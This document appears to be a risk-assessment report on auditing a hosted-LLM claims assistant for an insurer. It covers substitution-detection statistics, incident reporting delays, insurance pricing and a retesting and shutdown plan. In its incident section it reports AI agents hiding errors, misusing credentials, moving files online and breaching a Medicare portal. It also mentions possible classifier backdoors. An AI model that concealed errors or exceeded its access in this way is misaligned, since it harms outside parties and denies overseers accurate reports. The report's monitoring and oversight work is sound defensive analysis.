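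Suppose the company sends a share *ε* of requests to the substitute, and a share *q* of the substitute's answers are tells. Each request then has at least an *εq* chance of producing a tell, so the chance that *m* requests produce none is at most (1 − εq)^m. To keep the chance of missing the substitution below *δ*, the auditor needs this many requests:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and q = 0.2, this gives 3.0 / 0.02, or about 150 requests. This is the same rule of three, applied to tells instead of disclosures.

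The formula treats a single tell as proof of substitution, so the genuine model must almost never produce one. To keep the chance of a false alarm over 150 requests below 5%, the genuine model's rate must be at most 0.05/150, or one in 3,000. Closely related models seldom differ that clearly. The number of requests needed to distinguish them grows with 1/ε², so an auditor trying to detect half as much substitution needs four times as many requests.

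Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on mixtures of real answers from 17 models. When 30% of the answers came from a substitute model, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average using 80 requests, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that IRIS could distinguish well enough. Many of the other 54 pairs involved closely related models, and a company trying to save money might well substitute a smaller relative of the advertised model, so 85% is probably optimistic for a real case.

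A cheaper check may suit the insurer better. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asks for one-word answers, such as a random number or a favourite colour, and compares how often each answer occurs with a reference, which can come from the developer's own service. With about 120 requests, the method wrongly rejects 10.6% of genuine models and accepts the same share of impostors. An insurer that ran it weekly would get five or six false alarms a year. The method doesn't work on models whose hidden reasoning the customer can't switch off, and Bruckner excluded these from the study.

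### Why honest services cause false alarms

Two companies can run the same model honestly and still produce different text. Each chooses a temperature, which controls how strongly the service favours the most probable tokens. Companies may also discourage repetition, rule out unlikely words, or add their own instructions before the customer's, usually without documenting any of this. If a test compares a service with a single reference copy, a difference in these settings can look like a different model.

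Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to distinguish a change of settings from partial substitution. A change of settings tends to shift all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that remain odd at any temperature. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and scores how unlikely each answer is under that model. The auditor then finds the temperature at which the scores average zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor repeats this procedure on the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

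On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 test conditions. But the false-alarm rate depended heavily on which settings the calibration treated as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left out repetition penalties, one version of the test flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time. In one important case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's platform and writing long answers, the chance of detection was at most 7%.

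The researchers want to know whether a company is serving the model it bills for, so they count an alarm about a change of temperature as false. The insurer needs that alarm, because a change of temperature can invalidate its risk estimate. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the hosted model has a 97% chance of writing the right customer's name and a 3% chance of writing another's. At 1.5, the odds of the right name fall from about 32 to 1 to 32^(1/1.5), or about 10 to 1, and the chance of a wrong name triples to 9%. The insurer should therefore compare the service's current answers with its past ones and treat any lasting difference as a reason to retest.

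Suppliers can make these checks easier by cooperating. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which an auditor prepares a secret statistical pattern for each model before release and later looks for it in the summaries of the model's reasoning. The pattern verifies only the summary, and a different model might have written the answer. A contract that requires notice of any change to the model or its settings would be simpler for the insurer, with an identity test to check what the supplier reports.

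### What incident reports can and can't measure

After release, real failures provide further evidence. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw largely on news reports. They typically record what happened, who was harmed, and which system or company was allegedly involved. They help a company find kinds of failure it has not thought of, and the insurer could check each health-related entry against its fault tree.

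Incident databases are much less useful for estimating how often failures happen, because they rarely record how much people used the system. Suppose a database lists 12 disclosures by one chatbot and three by another. If the first handled 1.2 billion requests and the second 30 million, the first failed once per 100 million requests and the second once per ten million, so the second is ten times as likely to fail on a given request despite having fewer reports.

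The reports are also a selective sample. A journalist is more likely to write about a famous company or a strange failure than about a dental claim sent to the wrong person, and the person whose records leaked may never find out. A rise in reports could come from more failures, more use or more press attention. The cause of an incident can also be hard to identify. If the insurer's assistant showed someone the wrong file, a news story would probably name the hosted model's developer, although the fault might be in the document search.

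A company can report its own incidents in more detail, but it has to find them first. In September 2026 OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour by its agents, including hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online. These were the first cases published under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 6 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more would follow but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Ten days later the company disclosed another four. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but hadn't discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

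By then OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. A chart by date of publication would show a burst of misbehaviour in the autumn, while a chart by date of occurrence would show it in the spring and early summer. Recent months will nearly always look safer than they were, because some of their cases have yet to be disclosed. Health insurers have a similar problem because patients send in bills long after treatment, so actuaries routinely estimate the claims that have yet to arrive. They could estimate undisclosed AI cases the same way. If 40% of cases are usually disclosed within a month and an insurer knows of four from last month, it should expect about ten in total.

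The breach of an Australian government website shows where the delays can arise. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into a public reporting service for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server run its instructions without a password or private account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post, assembles this timeline from OpenAI's account and reports in the Guardian and TechCrunch:

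| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gains access | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing old records | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's signals intelligence service | 89 |
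| 22 September | The agency contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |

The public learned of the breach around the end of this period. Australia's prime minister said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

For about two thirds of the delay before the email, OpenAI had not noticed the access. It found the access only because the July break-in at Hugging Face led it to search its older records. If it had deleted those records after 30 days, it might never have known. The insurer should therefore keep enough of its own records to search for kinds of failure it learns about later. It should also give its suppliers an emergency contact that someone monitors, since a public inbox also delayed the Australians.

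These cases don't measure the risk of a released product. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the breach in internal training and evaluation, and Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the six September cases involved unreleased models. Calculating a failure rate from the 19 cases would require knowing how many tasks the agents attempted. The cases do show that the most serious harm to outsiders can occur before release, when a deployer hasn't started monitoring.

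### Whether insurance prices reveal the risk

Some insurers now exclude AI losses from general liability policies, while others sell policies designed to cover them. Neither the exclusions nor the prices of these policies provide a conclusive independent estimate of the risk.

Suppose an underwriter offers to cover the health insurer's disclosure losses for €90,000 a year, and a third of that pays for costs and profit. The price implies an expected loss of €60,000, well inside the health insurer's own range of €600 to €600,000. This would be valuable evidence if the underwriter had based the price on years of claims from similar assistants, but it would add nothing if the underwriter had used the same 3,000 clean tests. A buyer should ask what the price is based on and check the policy's limit, because the price may be low only because the policy pays out very little.

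An underwriter may exclude a risk because it can't estimate it, or because many customers could suffer the loss at once, so an exclusion doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Take 1,000 companies that each have a 1% chance a year of losing €1 million. If their losses are independent, the underwriter should expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 25. If all 1,000 companies use the same hosted model and fail together, the underwriter will on average pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The average is €10 million a year in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the underwriter. Dependence on a few model developers could therefore make AI losses hard to insure even if each customer's risk were small and well measured.

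### A retesting plan for the claims assistant

NIST advises organisations to test AI systems regularly while they are in operation, and to monitor the components as well as the whole. Regular tests alone would leave the insurer relying on an old estimate for weeks after a major change, so certain events should also trigger tests:

| Event | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| The hosted model has a new version, or fails two identity checks in a row | Replays a month of past requests and repeats the wrong-file tests |
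| A filter vendor updates its product | Sends the same 1,000 unsafe drafts through both filters and counts the joint misses |
| The contractor changes the classifier or adapter | Repeats the file, behaviour and backdoor tests for an adapted model |
| The assistant gets a new tool or permission | Looks for new unsafe interactions, then runs end-to-end tests |
| The mix of requests shifts | Recalculates the failure rate with the new shares, and tests any type of request with little data |
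| A disclosure occurs, or a supplier reports an incident | Searches old logs for similar cases and updates the risk model |
| Three months pass without any of these | Repeats a sample of all the tests |

Requiring two identity checks to fail on the same day limits false alarms. A single daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Adding a second, independent check would cut that to about one. If each check has a 77% chance of detecting a real change, both will detect it on a given day about 60% of the time, so a lasting change should be detected within days. The insurer should save a separate set of reference answers for each check, because if they shared a set that was unrepresentative, both could fail.

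Counting disclosures is too slow a way to detect an increase in risk. If disclosures average one a month, the insurer might set an alarm for any month with four or more, which would happen by chance about once in 50 months. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would take seven months on average to go off. The insurer would detect a change sooner by counting wrong files, which are far more common. The document search returns about 33 a day, and if that doubled to 67, the insurer would notice within a day or so. A program could count them by comparing the customer number on each retrieved file with that of the logged-in customer.

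For every request, the log should include the time, the version and settings of each part, the identifiers of the files retrieved, the draft answer, any tool calls, and the final message. Both filters should check every draft, even when the first has already blocked it, so that the insurer can keep measuring how often they miss the same leaks. The insurer should also record customers' complaints, since NIST wants user reports to feed into the evaluation. The log will contain medical details, so anyone who stole it could do more damage than the assistant's ordinary errors. The insurer could keep the full text for a few months, and after that only the versions, identifiers and filter decisions.

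The tests in the plan can't measure some risks, such as a backdoor in the classifier. NIST asks organisations to document such risks and to consider ways of tracking them when measurement techniques are inadequate or don't yet exist, but it doesn't prescribe a method. For the backdoor, the insurer could name a person responsible, watch for unusual phrases that recur in misrouted requests, and check every six months whether a better detector has appeared. In the meantime, it can limit the damage by requiring staff to approve any payment above €500.

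NIST also calls for a way to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and for clear responsibility for switching it off. The insurer should decide in advance who can switch off the assistant and how many disclosures would justify doing so. It should also rehearse the shutdown, because the call centre will have to handle customers' claims while the assistant is off.
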